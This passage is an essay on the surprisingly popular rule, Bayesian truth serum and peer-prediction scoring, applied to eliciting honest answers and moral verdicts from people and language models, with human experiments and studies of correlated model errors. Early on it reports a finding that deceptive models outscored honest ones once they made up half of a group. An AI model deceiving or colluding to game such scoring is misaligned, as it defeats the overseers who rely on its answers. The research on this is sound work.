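Their response is to drop the separate forecast. Participants only answer the question, and a third party, Carol, makes the predictions. Carol gives a probability for Bob's answer before she reads Alice's answer and another one afterwards. Alice's score is

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's answer) − log P(Bob's answer)

so she gains if her answer made Bob's less surprising to Carol. All participants take turns in Alice's and Bob's roles. The paper calls Carol the expert, although she can be a far weaker model than the participants. Her own reward depends on the accuracy of her probabilities.

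The numbers from the Philadelphia example show what this does to a coin-tosser. Before hearing from Alice, Carol thinks that Bob will say yes with probability 5/6. If Alice says yes, Carol raises this to 6/7, and if Alice says no, she lowers it to 5/7. With natural logarithms, Alice's scores are:

| | Bob answers "yes" | Bob answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Alice answers "yes" | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| Alice answers "no" | −0.15 | 0.54 |

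If Alice has evidence for "no", she expects 0.04 from answering no and −0.02 from answering yes. Averaged over both kinds of evidence, an honest participant expects about 0.01 and a coin-tosser about −0.02. A contrarian who always says no, because she always expects Bob to say yes, expects −0.04. Alice can still be dishonest without losing anything if she reliably reverses her true answers and Carol has learned to read them in reverse, because a reversed answer carries the same information.

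Qiu and colleagues adapt a classical theorem to this scheme. If all participants and experts share one prior over everyone's answers, then it is an equilibrium for all of them to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. The proof uses mutual information, which measures how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If Alice is honest, her expected score is the mutual information between her answer and the other participants' answers. Altering her answer before reporting it can remove information about Bob but can't add any, so she can't expect to gain.

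The theorem covers one participant who considers lying while the rest are honest, not groups who lie together. In one of the paper's tests, deceptive models scored better than honest ones once they made up half of the group. As with BTS, an honest answer can still be mistaken.

Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, and their second theorem replaces it with a large and diverse pool. Each participant and expert may have a different prior, provided that all the priors are independent draws from the same distribution. Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, in which nobody can expect to gain more than a small amount ε by lying. This holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of participants and the number of experts are each at least

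16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

Here |A| is the number of possible answers, I₀ limits how strongly one participant's answer can bear on another's, and L₀ limits how far two people's prior probabilities for the same answer can differ. Suppose I₀ and L₀ are both 1, so two people's prior probabilities can differ by a factor of up to 2.7. For a yes/no question with ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula then requires about 2,800 participants and as many experts. An ε of 0.05 is not very strict, since a liar in the Philadelphia example loses only about 0.06. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the paper's experiments often used four participants or fewer. The scores resisted deception better in science and mathematics than in other subjects, which Qiu and colleagues tentatively attribute to smaller differences between priors in those two.

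### Evidence that only one participant holds

A score that depends on predicting other people's answers can fail to reward a model for identifying what its raters miss. In the case of the cashier whose sister filed a disciplinary write-up, suppose a model identifies a morally important detail that no rater has thought of and that is unrelated to anything they did consider. Knowing the detail doesn't help Carol predict any rater's verdict, so the mutual information is zero and reporting it earns nothing. If the model has to give a one-word verdict, the detail can even lower its score, because a verdict that reflects only the considerations it shares with the raters would predict theirs better. The honesty theorem doesn't rule this out, because it treats a participant's answer as all the private information she has.

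Superior knowledge earns a reward only if other participants' answers partly reflect it. Suppose Alice knows for certain that Philadelphia is not Pennsylvania's capital. A third of people have evidence for "no", so she expects a reward of 0.08 for saying no, about twice what an ordinary no voter expects. If nobody else had any evidence about Harrisburg, her knowledge would earn her nothing.

Qiu and colleagues suggest making the group so large and varied that Alice can never be sure she is the only one who knows something. They describe this as more a heuristic than a robust solution. It keeps her from hiding what she knows, but it doesn't help an organiser recognise knowledge that only she has.

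Kong and Schoenebeck studied a milder form of the problem. Students who grade each other's essays can check the length, the quality of the writing and the quality of the argument, each of which takes more effort than the last. In their worked example, a grader who checks only length and writing shares 0.919 units of information with a grader who has checked everything. Assessing the argument as well raises this to 0.931, an increase of little more than 1 percent. Their remedy is to reward separately, and at a much higher rate, the information a report adds about the argument once length and writing are known. But at least two graders must assess the argument, because otherwise there is no second assessment to compare with. A model that alone understood some moral consideration would have the same problem.

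### Substitutes for a crowd

The simplest way to turn one model into many respondents is to ask it the same question many times. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) proves that when respondents are equally accurate and their answers are conditionally independent, no other way of combining the answers beats a majority vote. The paper applies this result to repeated samples from one model. Under those assumptions, the SP rule could not improve on a majority vote.

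The independence assumption is doubtful, however, because the same trained network produces every answer. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, between 0.7 and 1.0. The most common answer changed in only 2.9 percent of cases. If a model answers "wrong" in 90 of 100 runs, another 900 runs will measure that tendency more precisely but add no evidence about whether the act is wrong. Asking the model to forecast its own runs would mostly test how well it predicts its own answers. Resampling could work as a crowd only if the runs drew on different evidence, for instance if each received different facts about the case.

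*On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (Goel, 2023) adapts the SP idea to a single model's text, without a crowd. Choosing "surprisingly likely" responses improved the accuracy of GPT-2 and LLaMA-2, both now very old, by up to 24 percentage points on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. In some cases the method didn't help or made the answers worse, and identifying those cases requires an answer key.

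Pooling different models brings in more variety, but less than the number of models suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine models. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of models would count as only about 2.6 votes (1/0.391). Shared knowledge can't fully explain the correlation. When Denisov-Blanch and colleagues gave models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D, the correlation between some pairs of models reached 0.35, although there was no correct answer.

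Choosing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the probability that two models both accept the same false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. In one of their comparisons, pairing models from different families lowered ρ from 0.36 to 0.26. If each model accepts 20 percent of false claims, this reduces joint acceptance only from 9.8 to 8.2 percent, and 4 percent of the total would remain even with no correlation. What they measured was a fall from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal activity, and a slight rise with another. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found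 that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

Pooling sometimes works. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), agreement across different models picked out correct solutions to competition mathematics problems 20 percentage points more often than a vote among one model's own samples. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote of 15 models was right 84 percent of the time on Colombian law, while the best single model was right 91 percent of the time. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) got more accurate forecasts of real events from 15 models than from any one of them, but only with weights learned from 160 questions whose outcomes were known. Nobody has an equivalent set of settled moral questions to learn such weights from.

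The SP rule also needs an informed minority that foresees the majority's mistake, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found one among language models. Ai and colleagues prove that in a finite pool of models with different accuracies, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under the SP rule than under majority voting. They shuffle the option labels for every question, so no label is more popular than another beforehand. This removes the kind of lean the rule corrected in the Philadelphia example.

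Qiu and colleagues also propose pooling models with human reasoners, which would add variety and ensure that human preferences are represented. The two-way test would then require raters to predict the model's answers as well as each other's. The large-pool theorem would require the priors of people and models to be drawn from one distribution, which is implausible for raters and a system trained on much of the internet. Conditional independence is also doubtful if developers trained the model on these raters' judgments, because its verdict may then partly repeat evidence already in the raters' votes. And one model among 100 people can move the vote by only about one percentage point, so the people would decide almost every result.

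Leaving the model out of the pool may be better. Raters would give their own verdicts and predict each other's, and the SP rule would identify the questions on which the minority's answer is surprisingly popular. If the model rejected the majority's verdict much more often on those questions than on others, that would suggest that it shares something with the better-informed raters, provided that the rule's assumptions hold for the questions asked. The comparison could not detect knowledge that no rater has, because such knowledge would not affect the raters' votes or predictions.

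## Theory: applying the method to moral questions

The proof behind the SP rule compares the actual world with a counterfactual one, such as a world in which Philadelphia is the capital. The two worlds are less obvious when the question is whether the supervisor was wrong to write up her sister. They might differ in a moral fact, with the write-up wrong in one and acceptable in the other. They might differ in the verdict people would reach if they knew more or thought longer. Or there may be no fact at all, only attitudes that a survey can count. The SP rule selects an answer in all three cases, but what that answer means depends on which case holds.

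### Moral facts

Moral realists hold that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are right, the SP rule can find the moral truth only if people are more likely to call an act wrong when it is wrong than when it isn't. This condition fails if people's verdicts come entirely from upbringing or self-interest and would have been the same whatever the moral facts were.

Respondents also need a rough idea of how votes depend on the truth. People know of big cities that are capitals and big cities that are not, so they can guess how often others confuse the two. But realists think that discrimination against women, for example, is wrong in every society, even one where everybody approves of it. So nobody can visit a society where it is permissible and count how many people condemn it there. The same problem arises in mathematics, since the small circle in the puzzle could not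 have turned any number of times except 4. But people have seen many worked solutions in mathematics and know how often the obvious answer is wrong, while they have no such record for moral questions.

The usual defence of majority rule depends on voters being right about moral facts more than half the time on average. Schamberger (2021) doubts that they are, in *The metaethical dilemma of epistemic democracy*. If they were, democracies should make much the same decisions, but some parliaments have legalized same-sex marriage and active euthanasia and others have refused. This objection is weaker against the SP rule, which allows for mistaken majorities. But if the rule finds moral facts, it should give the same answers in different countries, at least where circumstances are similar, which surveys could test.

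The rule might fail such a test even on a question of fact. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* compared people's beliefs in 11 countries with their estimates of what others believed. In seven countries, people underestimated the share who thought climate change was mainly human-caused, in Brazil by 12 points. In the other four they overestimated it, in China by 17 points. Applied to the yes-or-no question of whether humans are the main cause, the SP rule would give "yes" in Brazil and "no" in China, although the correct answer is the same in both countries and, according to scientists, is yes.

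*The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions* (Sinhababu, 2022) proposes a way to assess moral beliefs without assuming any moral answers. Researchers would identify the psychological process that produces a belief, measure how often that process gets nonmoral questions right, and trust its moral results to the same degree. Sinhababu compares this to Galileo's telescope, which astronomers could trust when viewing Jupiter's moons because it used the same optics as when viewing distant objects on Earth. Contradictions also count against a process, whichever belief is true. If a process leads half of people to call an act wrong and the other half to call the same act permissible, it is right no more than half the time.

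By this standard, the SP rule's success with state capitals is poor evidence that it works on moral questions, because people probably recall capitals from memory and judge acts in some other way. Success on questions about people's motives, such as whether the supervisor acted out of spite, would be more relevant, provided the truth later came out so the answers could be checked. But it would persuade only someone who accepts that people use the same process to judge motives as to judge right and wrong.

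### The verdict after reflection

According to ideal observer theory, the right verdict is the one a fully informed and impartial person would give. *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* draws on this theory in a proposal for building human morality into AI, with the allocation of donor kidneys as the test case. Such a theory is attractive for the SP rule because it makes the two worlds fairly ordinary. In one, people would condemn the write-up after learning the facts and thinking about them, and in the other they would not.

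The rule could then work if some respondents have already done this thinking and can predict the first reactions of those who haven't. A respondent might at first blame the cashier for losing the receipts, then realize that nobody had told her to keep them. That respondent could easily predict that many others will still blame the cashier because they won't think past their first reaction.

Researchers can partly check this version by giving people the missing information, letting them talk, and asking again. *Reaching consensus in polarized moral debates* (2024) gave participants at popular events four scenarios, each describing a controversial action, and examined whether a group's collective decision could be inferred from its members' initial beliefs. An experimenter who also collected predictions at the start could see whether groups tend to move toward the surprisingly popular verdict.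 That would be encouraging but not conclusive, because groups can also move toward their most stubborn members. If well-informed, thoughtful people stay evenly divided on an issue, there is no single reflective verdict to find.

### Only attitudes

Suppose instead that there is no moral fact and no verdict on which everyone would converge. In a survey, 40 percent of people call an act wrong and predict on average that 45 percent will do so. The other 60 percent call it not wrong and predict that 20 percent will call it wrong. The average prediction is

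0.4 × 45 + 0.6 × 20 = 30 percent

so "wrong", with 40 percent of the vote, is surprisingly popular. The rule has no way to abstain. When one of two answers gets fewer votes than predicted, the other necessarily gets more, so there is a winner unless the average prediction is exactly right.

Schamberger discusses moral majoritarianism, the view that a political decision is correct if it is correct from the majority's point of view. If that view held for this act, "not wrong" would be correct by definition, and the SP rule could only introduce an error by overruling it.

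The predictions in this example do give a warning that the two-world model may not fit. Ideal respondents in that model all miss the actual share in the same direction, but here one camp predicts more than 40 percent and the other predicts less. However, real predictions are noisy enough to split this way on factual questions too, and if they all missed in the same direction, that would not show that there is a moral fact.

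The surplus of 10 points does show that people misjudged how common a view was. Psychologists and economists call this pluralistic ignorance, especially when most people privately hold an opinion and wrongly believe that most others reject it. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) reports a clear case of misjudgment among 500 young married men in Riyadh. In an anonymous survey, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers paid the men for accurate guesses about the others in their session, many of whom they knew, and about three-quarters still guessed too low. In a national survey, 82 percent agreed and 92 percent underestimated that figure.

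Support for women working was therefore both popular and surprisingly popular, probably because the men seldom discussed the subject. Those who discussed it least misjudged the level of support most. When the researchers told half of the men in Riyadh the true level of support in their session, 32 percent of them signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 percent of the others. These results don't show whether the majority was morally right.

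When people conceal a view from each other, others tend to underestimate its support, so an anonymous survey may find it surprisingly popular whether or not it is admirable. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a finding that most white Americans in 1968 substantially overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation, which would have made opposition to segregation surprisingly popular. But people hide ugly views too. In *From Extreme to Mainstream*, Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin (2020) studied willingness to express xenophobic views around the 2016 US election. Kellogg Insight reports that in one experiment, among participants who learned that Hillary Clinton had won locally, 20 percent were willing to donate to an anti-immigrant group in public and 30 percent in private. The difference almost vanished among those who thought that Donald Trump had won locally.

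Some people may also conceal their views from the survey. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a robot that learned norms from people's stated preferences could enforce norms that many of them want to abandon. The SP rule would have the same problem, because it counts only the views people are willing to report. In the Saudi national survey, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested for this by asking some respondents only how many statements on a list they supported, which hid their opinion of any single one. Support estimated this way was 80 percent, so the men had apparently answered the direct question honestly.

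We should also normally expect a surplus whether or not there is a moral fact. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed 81 papers covering 434 perceptions of other people. More than half of respondents came within half a standard deviation of the truth for only a fifth of the beliefs that were compared with it. The errors mostly fell on one side of the truth, so averaging the predictions does not remove them.

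The result can also depend on which aspect of an issue the survey asks about. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* largely replicated the underestimate among students at King Saud University in Riyadh, but found markedly different patterns in the answers to three questions about how women's work affects the family.

### Disagreement about facts and about values

The SP rule can apply when people share a moral standard but disagree because some of them know facts that others don't. Suppose all raters think the supervisor's write-up was wrong if the shop's rules required a warning first, and acceptable otherwise, but not all of them know the rules. If the rules require a warning, 40 percent of raters have heard so and call the write-up wrong. If the rules don't, about 7 percent mistakenly believe they do. The raters know these percentages and start out thinking the two possibilities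 are about equally likely.

By Bayes' rule, a rater who has heard of the requirement is 85 percent sure that it exists. She predicts

0.85 × 40 + 0.15 × 7 = 35 percent

for "wrong". A rater who hasn't heard of it thinks it 39 percent likely and predicts 20 percent. If the rules do require a warning, the average prediction is 26 percent and the actual share is 40 percent. The SP rule chooses "wrong", which is correct by the standard that all the raters accept.

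The same votes and predictions could come from a survey about whether a doctor may help a terminally ill patient who asks to die. Both camps may know the patient's prognosis, the law and the safeguards. One camp gives priority to the patient's choice, and the other thinks that deliberately ending a life is always wrong. If they had a common prior, they should agree once they had shared all their evidence, but few people on either side would expect that. If their priors differ, the surplus shows only that one camp is larger than people predicted.

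Printing the relevant facts above the question would help distinguish these cases. If everyone could read the shop's rules, the disagreement about the write-up should disappear, but the one about assisted dying should mostly remain. Many questions involve both kinds of disagreement, such as Schamberger's examples of how to respond to climate change or a pandemic, which depend on scientific facts and on what people value. An experimenter could ask about the facts separately and apply the SP rule only to those answers.

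Respondents can't be relied on to do the sorting themselves. *Beliefs about Childhood Vaccination in the United States* reports that people tend to classify a statement as fact when they believe nearly everyone agrees with it. Whether someone calls a moral claim factual may therefore partly reflect her forecast of other people's answers.

### Minorities that know they are minorities

There is still a reasonable case for trying the rule on moral questions. It needs no answer key, and Prelec and colleagues say that it can handle even panel decisions about artistic merit, which are at least as hard to settle as many moral disputes. The post *Majoritarian Philosophy* includes surprising popularity among philosophy professors among its four indicators for estimating philosophical truth. People with unusual moral views also often know that their views are unusual. Someone who thinks eating meat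 is wrong can see at most restaurants that the majority disagrees, while someone who has never questioned eating meat may not know how many people object to it. Similarly, in the Philadelphia question, people who knew about Harrisburg expected to be outvoted. In a 2017 article from MIT's news office, Prelec said the argument is "in a very rough sense" that people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention.

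Cranks often don't know that most people disagree with them. This partly answers the objection that cranks and partisans, too, know that others disagree with them. Pennycook's *Overconfidently Conspiratorial* reports eight studies with 4,181 American adults. Conspiracy beliefs were in the majority on only 12 percent of 150 questions, but believers thought they were in the majority 93 percent of the time.

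Such overconfidence can keep the SP rule from selecting a fringe belief. Suppose that 10 percent of people believe a conspiracy theory and predict that 60 percent will agree, while everyone else correctly predicts 10 percent. The average prediction is 15 percent, which is more than the actual 10 percent, so the rule rejects the theory. But if the nonbelievers predicted only 3 percent, the average would fall below 10 percent and the rule would select the theory, as it did the doomsday sect's belief. Conspiracy theories are also factual claims, and people with eccentric moral views may be better at estimating how many others share them.

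Partisans know roughly how their opponents' moral views differ from their own. Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, had 2,212 Americans fill out a questionnaire about moral concerns, either for themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People across the political spectrum got the direction of the differences right but exaggerated their size. Since both liberals and conservatives can predict the direction in which the other side differs, this ability can't show which side is better informed.

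Prelec's remark is also looser than the rule. If 5 percent of people think eating meat is wrong and everybody knows this, that verdict has no surplus.

### Could reformers predict their contemporaries?

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues point out that past and future people are not equally able to predict each other. They ask what this implies about moral progress but leave the question open. An argument for progress might begin with slavery. Abolitionists had grown up among people who accepted slavery, so they knew how those people would defend it. Many of the defenders could hardly have imagined that their descendants would find it abhorrent. The abolitionists seem similar to the students who answered 4 to the circle puzzle and knew that most others would answer 3.

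But part of this comparison is between generations, and the later generation has an unfair advantage because it can read what the earlier one wrote, as people today can read what slaveholders wrote. Later generations would therefore be the better predictors even if morals had steadily declined.

The comparison also uses only reformers whose cause won. Early twentieth-century eugenicists thought they were ahead of their time, and they too could have predicted their religious neighbors' objections. If their program had won, their descendants might now cite that foresight as a sign of moral insight.

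Later agreement also doesn't prove that the winners were right. *Contra Huemer On Morals* (2015) makes this point against the philosopher Michael Huemer, who treats centuries of movement toward one ethical outlook as a sign of objective moral truth. The essay replies that people in a dozen civilizations have also converged on wearing neckties. Schamberger adds that many Western states have recently converged on restricting immigration and asylum, and he doubts that they were right to do so.

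A fairer test would compare reformers with opponents living at the same time, who could all listen to one another. The Riyadh study comes close. Men who supported women's work underestimated support for it by 6.7 percentage points on average, while opponents underestimated it by 11, so the supporters were the better forecasters. Moral insight isn't needed to explain this, because Bursztyn and Yang found that people's estimates of others' attitudes lean toward their own. When most people underestimate support for a change, this tendency makes supporters' estimates more accurate and opponents' less accurate. If most of the men had overestimated support, the same tendency would have made the opponents the better forecasters.

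## Experiments with people

Most tests of the SP rule have used questions with known answers, so that researchers could count its mistakes. Prelec and colleagues published the first large set together with their theory. They asked 490 either/or questions in seven surveys:

| Questions | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 50 on state capitals | 51 business students at MIT |
| The same 50 | 32 students at Princeton |
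| The same 50 | 33 people from MIT |
| 80 on trivia | 39 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks |
| 80 photographs of skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists |
| 90 twentieth-century artworks, worth more or less than $30,000 | 20 art professionals |
| The same 90 | 20 MIT graduate students who had taken no art courses |

Across all the surveys, the SP rule made 21.3 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. Where respondents also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 percent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. It also made 22.2 percent fewer errors than choosing the answer whose supporters were most confident, but that difference was not statistically significant.

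### Capitals and trivia

On state capitals, the SP rule made 48 percent fewer errors than majority voting. Every statement named the state's largest city, as in "Birmingham is the capital of Alabama", but the largest city is the capital in only 17 of the 50 states. So people who went by size kept making the same mistake, and people who knew better could easily guess why. In one survey, 68 percent said that Seattle is the capital of Washington, but respondents predicted on average that 89 percent would say so, so the rule correctly chose "no".

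On trivia, the reduction was only 14 percent, although the majority made many mistakes that the rule could have corrected. Prelec and colleagues had used pilot surveys to select questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half of them. One was whether Portuguese is the official language of Mozambique. It is, but only 30 percent of pilot respondents got this right.

The predictions on the trivia questions gave the SP rule few chances to overrule the majority. Respondents predicted a split of between 40 and 60 percent on 81 percent of these questions, compared with 22 percent of the questions in the other surveys, perhaps because they had little idea what others would say. With an average prediction of 55 percent, for example, the rule overrules the majority only when the vote falls between 50 and 55 percent.

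### Expensive art

For each artwork, respondents chose one of four price bands and predicted what share of their group would price it above $30,000. Both groups priced most of the works below that. This is reasonable for an individual, because expensive artworks are rare. But adding up 20 votes counts this shared knowledge 20 times. The average professional had about a 30 percent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, while their majority vote did so only about 10 percent of the time.

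Respondents expected few votes for a high price, so a work didn't need many such votes to exceed their predictions. The SP rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to label a work "expensive" from 50 percent to about 25 percent. If 8 of the 20 professionals priced a work above $30,000, the majority verdict would be "cheap", but the SP verdict would usually be "expensive". The lower threshold removed the bias toward low prices in both groups.

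The art result shows that the rule can work even when nobody knows the answer the way some people know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many respondents had weak evidence about a work's value, and the rule separated that evidence from what everybody already believed about prices. Moral verdicts could have a similar bias if people start from the reasonable assumption that most everyday acts are acceptable.

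### Correct answers that almost nobody gives

The SP rule requires the organiser to list the possible answers beforehand. In tests of their thinking-hierarchy method, Kong and colleagues avoided this by letting people write their own answer and the answers they expected from others. On the circle puzzle, the method ranked the correct answer first, though few people gave it. It also succeeded on a question about the river between China and North Korea, although the most common answer, given by 74 people, was wrong and only 3 people gave the right one.

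The most common answer was wrong on 36 of the 152 questions, and the method's top-ranked answer was wrong on 18. The method got 5 more questions right out of 35 in mathematics, 5 more out of 30 on the board game Go, 6 more out of 44 in general knowledge and 2 more out of 43 on the pronunciation of Chinese characters. It discards any answer given by 3 percent of respondents or fewer, so it can't find a correct answer much rarer than the one about the river. That answer had only three supporters, so a few different predictions might also have changed the ranking.

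Kong and colleagues found that their model fit the data better on questions where its top-ranked answer was correct, so a poor fit could serve as a warning on questions without an answer key. They also asked a class of students why bar chairs are high. The most common answer was that the counter is high, but the method ranked "better eye contact with people who stand" above it. Without an agreed answer, it is hard to tell whether the method's choice is a deeper explanation or just sounds cleverer. The same difficulty would arise with moral questions.

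### Sports, elections and school science

The results are less favourable when people predict events. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, ran three studies with plans registered in advance. Students predicted American football games, Mechanical Turk workers predicted races in the 2018 US midterm elections, and a group made up largely of fans from online forums predicted basketball games. Everyone also estimated how many others would agree with them. The table shows the number of correct predictions, with ties counted as half:

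| | Contests | Majority vote | Weighted by confidence | SP rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 116.5 | 120 | 111 |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 216 | 127.5 | 129 | 130 |
| Elections, all workers | 110 | 87 | 87.5 | 88 |
| Elections, self-described experts | 110 | 85 | 84 | 79 |
| Elections, best scorers on a knowledge quiz | 110 | 87.5 | 88 | 91 |
| Basketball, whole group | 465 | 306.5 | 304.5 | 313 |

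The SP rule made little difference or did worse than majority voting among people without special knowledge. It did best every time among people who had shown their knowledge in a quiz, but by margins small enough to be due to chance. The basketball group as a whole was also knowledgeable, scoring far higher on its quiz than ordinary students. Among people who only called themselves experts on politics, the rule did worse than majority voting. The website FiveThirtyEight's statistical forecasts beat every method in the table.

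One reason may be that people are poor at predicting agreement about sports. In an earlier football study, which Rutchick and colleagues set out to repeat, the agreement people predicted had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the actual agreement. Another reason is that an upset may depend on an injury or a lucky bounce that no fan could have foreseen.

Even on questions of fact, the SP rule may outperform majority voting only when there is a tempting wrong answer. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reports that Wilkening and colleagues (2022) reproduced the success with state capitals, but that the rule did not significantly improve on majority voting in their new test of 500 true-or-false statements from school science. These statements varied in difficulty but were not built around a tempting wrong answer. People who have forgotten a scientific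 fact may guess either way, and those who remember it have no special reason to know which way the others will guess.

Prelec told Scientific American that "in the majority of cases the expert knows what the non-expert will think." Questions about state capitals fit this description, but a football fan who expects an upset can know that most people favour the other team without being any more likely to be right.

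*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) proposed giving more weight to people whose own probability differs more from the one they expect others to give. The idea is that such people probably have information that others lack. In Wilkening and colleagues' 2022 tests, this method was significantly more accurate than the SP rule, which uses the same kind of answers.

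People's predictions about others can also help researchers forecast how the group will behave. *Sailing the seas of social uncertainty* asked 1,869 students at the University of Kansas how likely they and others were to take precautions against COVID-19. Forecasts made with the SP rule were accurate, but forecasts that weighted answers by confidence came closest to the observed rate of mask-wearing.

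### Rankings

Four countries can be ranked by population in 24 possible orders, and few people could sensibly predict what percentage of other participants would choose each one. Hosseini, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, asked for simpler predictions, such as the order other participants would choose most often. Their method then compares the countries two at a time and converts each predicted order into a percentage.

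For example, suppose that 40 percent of people correctly rank Russia above Vietnam, and that everyone expects the opposite order to be more common. In one version of the conversion, a person who ranks Russia higher counts as predicting that 35 percent will agree with her. A person who ranks Vietnam higher counts as predicting that 40 percent will put Russia above it. The average prediction for Russia above Vietnam is

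0.4 × 35 + 0.6 × 40 = 38 percent

and the actual share is 40 percent, so the method places Russia higher.

Hosseini and colleagues tested this with 720 Mechanical Turk workers and 60 questions about countries, films and paintings. The workers' individual votes picked the top item about as often as random guessing would. When workers gave full rankings for both their votes and their predictions, the SP method found the top item more often than six standard voting rules, even though those rules used three times as many responses. The advantage held for countries and films but not clearly for paintings, the hardest subject. The SP method also recovered the complete order better than all six rules on all three subjects.

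These results suggest that more detailed predictions are more useful than more detailed votes, if an organiser has to choose. The method worked better when people named one top item and predicted a full ranking than when they ranked everything and predicted only the top item. However, the researchers chose the conversion percentages by checking which worked best on 15 questions with known answers, so this version needs at least a partial answer key.

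### Paying for honest answers

BTS is harder to test than the SP rule because researchers use it mostly where they can't check an individual's answer, so they usually test whether it changes people's answers. Philipp Schoenegger (2021) asked people seven questions from philosophy and psychology, which they answered on a Likert scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Offering bonuses based on BTS significantly changed the distribution of answers to four of the questions. The average effect across all seven was a Cramér's V of 0.117, where zero means that two groups' answers have the same distribution and higher values mean that the distributions differ more.

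Schoenegger and Verheyen failed to replicate the result in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, a registered report, which is a study whose plan reviewers approve before anyone collects the data. They put the same seven questions to 706 people in the UK and told 170 of them that an algorithm published in *Science* would score their answers for truthfulness, with a £1 bonus for the top third. None of the seven questions showed a significant difference between this group and the 178 people who received only the basic payment. The closest was a question about modesty, with a p-value of 0.007006 against a threshold of 0.007.

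The average V was 0.087. In groups of this size, chance alone would produce a value of about 0.08 or more, so the average is not evidence of a smaller effect. The study had enough participants to detect effects of about 0.1, but not to rule out weaker ones. It also couldn't show whether people were already answering honestly, in which case an incentive for honesty would have had no effect.

Schoenegger and Verheyen also tested whether making a prediction changes a person's own answer. One group predicted other people's answers on the same page as their own, without any bonus. This group's own answers differed significantly from those of the basic-payment group on one of the seven questions, which was about the nature of truth, but not on the two about torture and moral responsibility. Other tests, which allowed for chance variation in both groups, found no significant differences. There is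 therefore little sign that predicting other people's answers changes a person's own, though the study was not large enough to rule out a small effect.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for encouraging people to answer truthfully when nobody can check their answers, and judged the evidence for them limited and generally weak. Many of the methods are too complicated to explain to participants. In most tests of BTS, researchers simply told people that honest answers would earn them the most money. Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, because it tests whether people believe the promise, not whether the scoring rule works. By this account, scoring answers at random should work just as well if participants believed that it rewarded honesty.

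The promise seems to help when people have a reason to lie. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who had to give up the money donated 44 percent of their earnings, while people who only said what they would donate claimed 77 percent. With the promise about BTS, the claim fell to 47 percent. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect in votes on donating to a public good. Forty percent voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and 66 percent for a hypothetical one with the promise. A survey of moral views could have the same problem, since people may want to appear better than they are.

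There is much less evidence about the scoring rule itself. In another experiment, Weaver and Prelec asked 27 people whether they recognised various names, some of them invented. They showed people their BTS scores after each answer, but didn't explain the scoring or ask for honesty. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented names as the experiment went on, which suggests they learned from the scores.

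Scoring can also make people less honest. Gao and colleagues (2014) had people play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly and told them what each combination of reports would pay. The players soon settled on dishonest reports that paid more than honest ones, while people paid a fixed fee reported more truthfully. Lehmann concludes that none of these methods is ready for use in science, policy or business.

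### Predicting other people's moral verdicts

None of the tests of the SP rule described above used a moral question. The art surveys did collect both personal verdicts and forecasts of other people's verdicts, but on a matter of taste. Prelec and colleagues asked respondents to give each work a thumbs up or a thumbs down and to predict how many professionals and students would give it a thumbs up. Their 2017 analysis used only the answers about price.

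Schoenegger and Verheyen asked participants to rate statements about the permissibility of torture and about moral responsibility, and to estimate what percentage of people would choose each of the seven points on the scale. The study used these predictions to calculate bonuses and to equalise the time people spent, but did not report the predictions' accuracy. The data are public, so other researchers could check it and test whether the SP rule would overturn the majority on torture. About half of the participants made their predictions only after answering all seven questions, so researchers could also test whether the order matters.

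The best evidence on how accurately people predict each other's moral views comes from the studies described earlier of men in Riyadh and of American liberals and conservatives. They suggest that people have some idea of what others think, but their errors can easily exceed the few points that often decide the result under the SP rule.

The false consensus effect appears in these predictions too, though its size varies widely. The predictions of students who agreed to wear the "Repent" sign differed by 31 points from those of students who refused. In Riyadh, the predictions of men who supported women's work differed by only about 4 points from those of men who opposed it, perhaps because the men knew many of the people they were guessing about.

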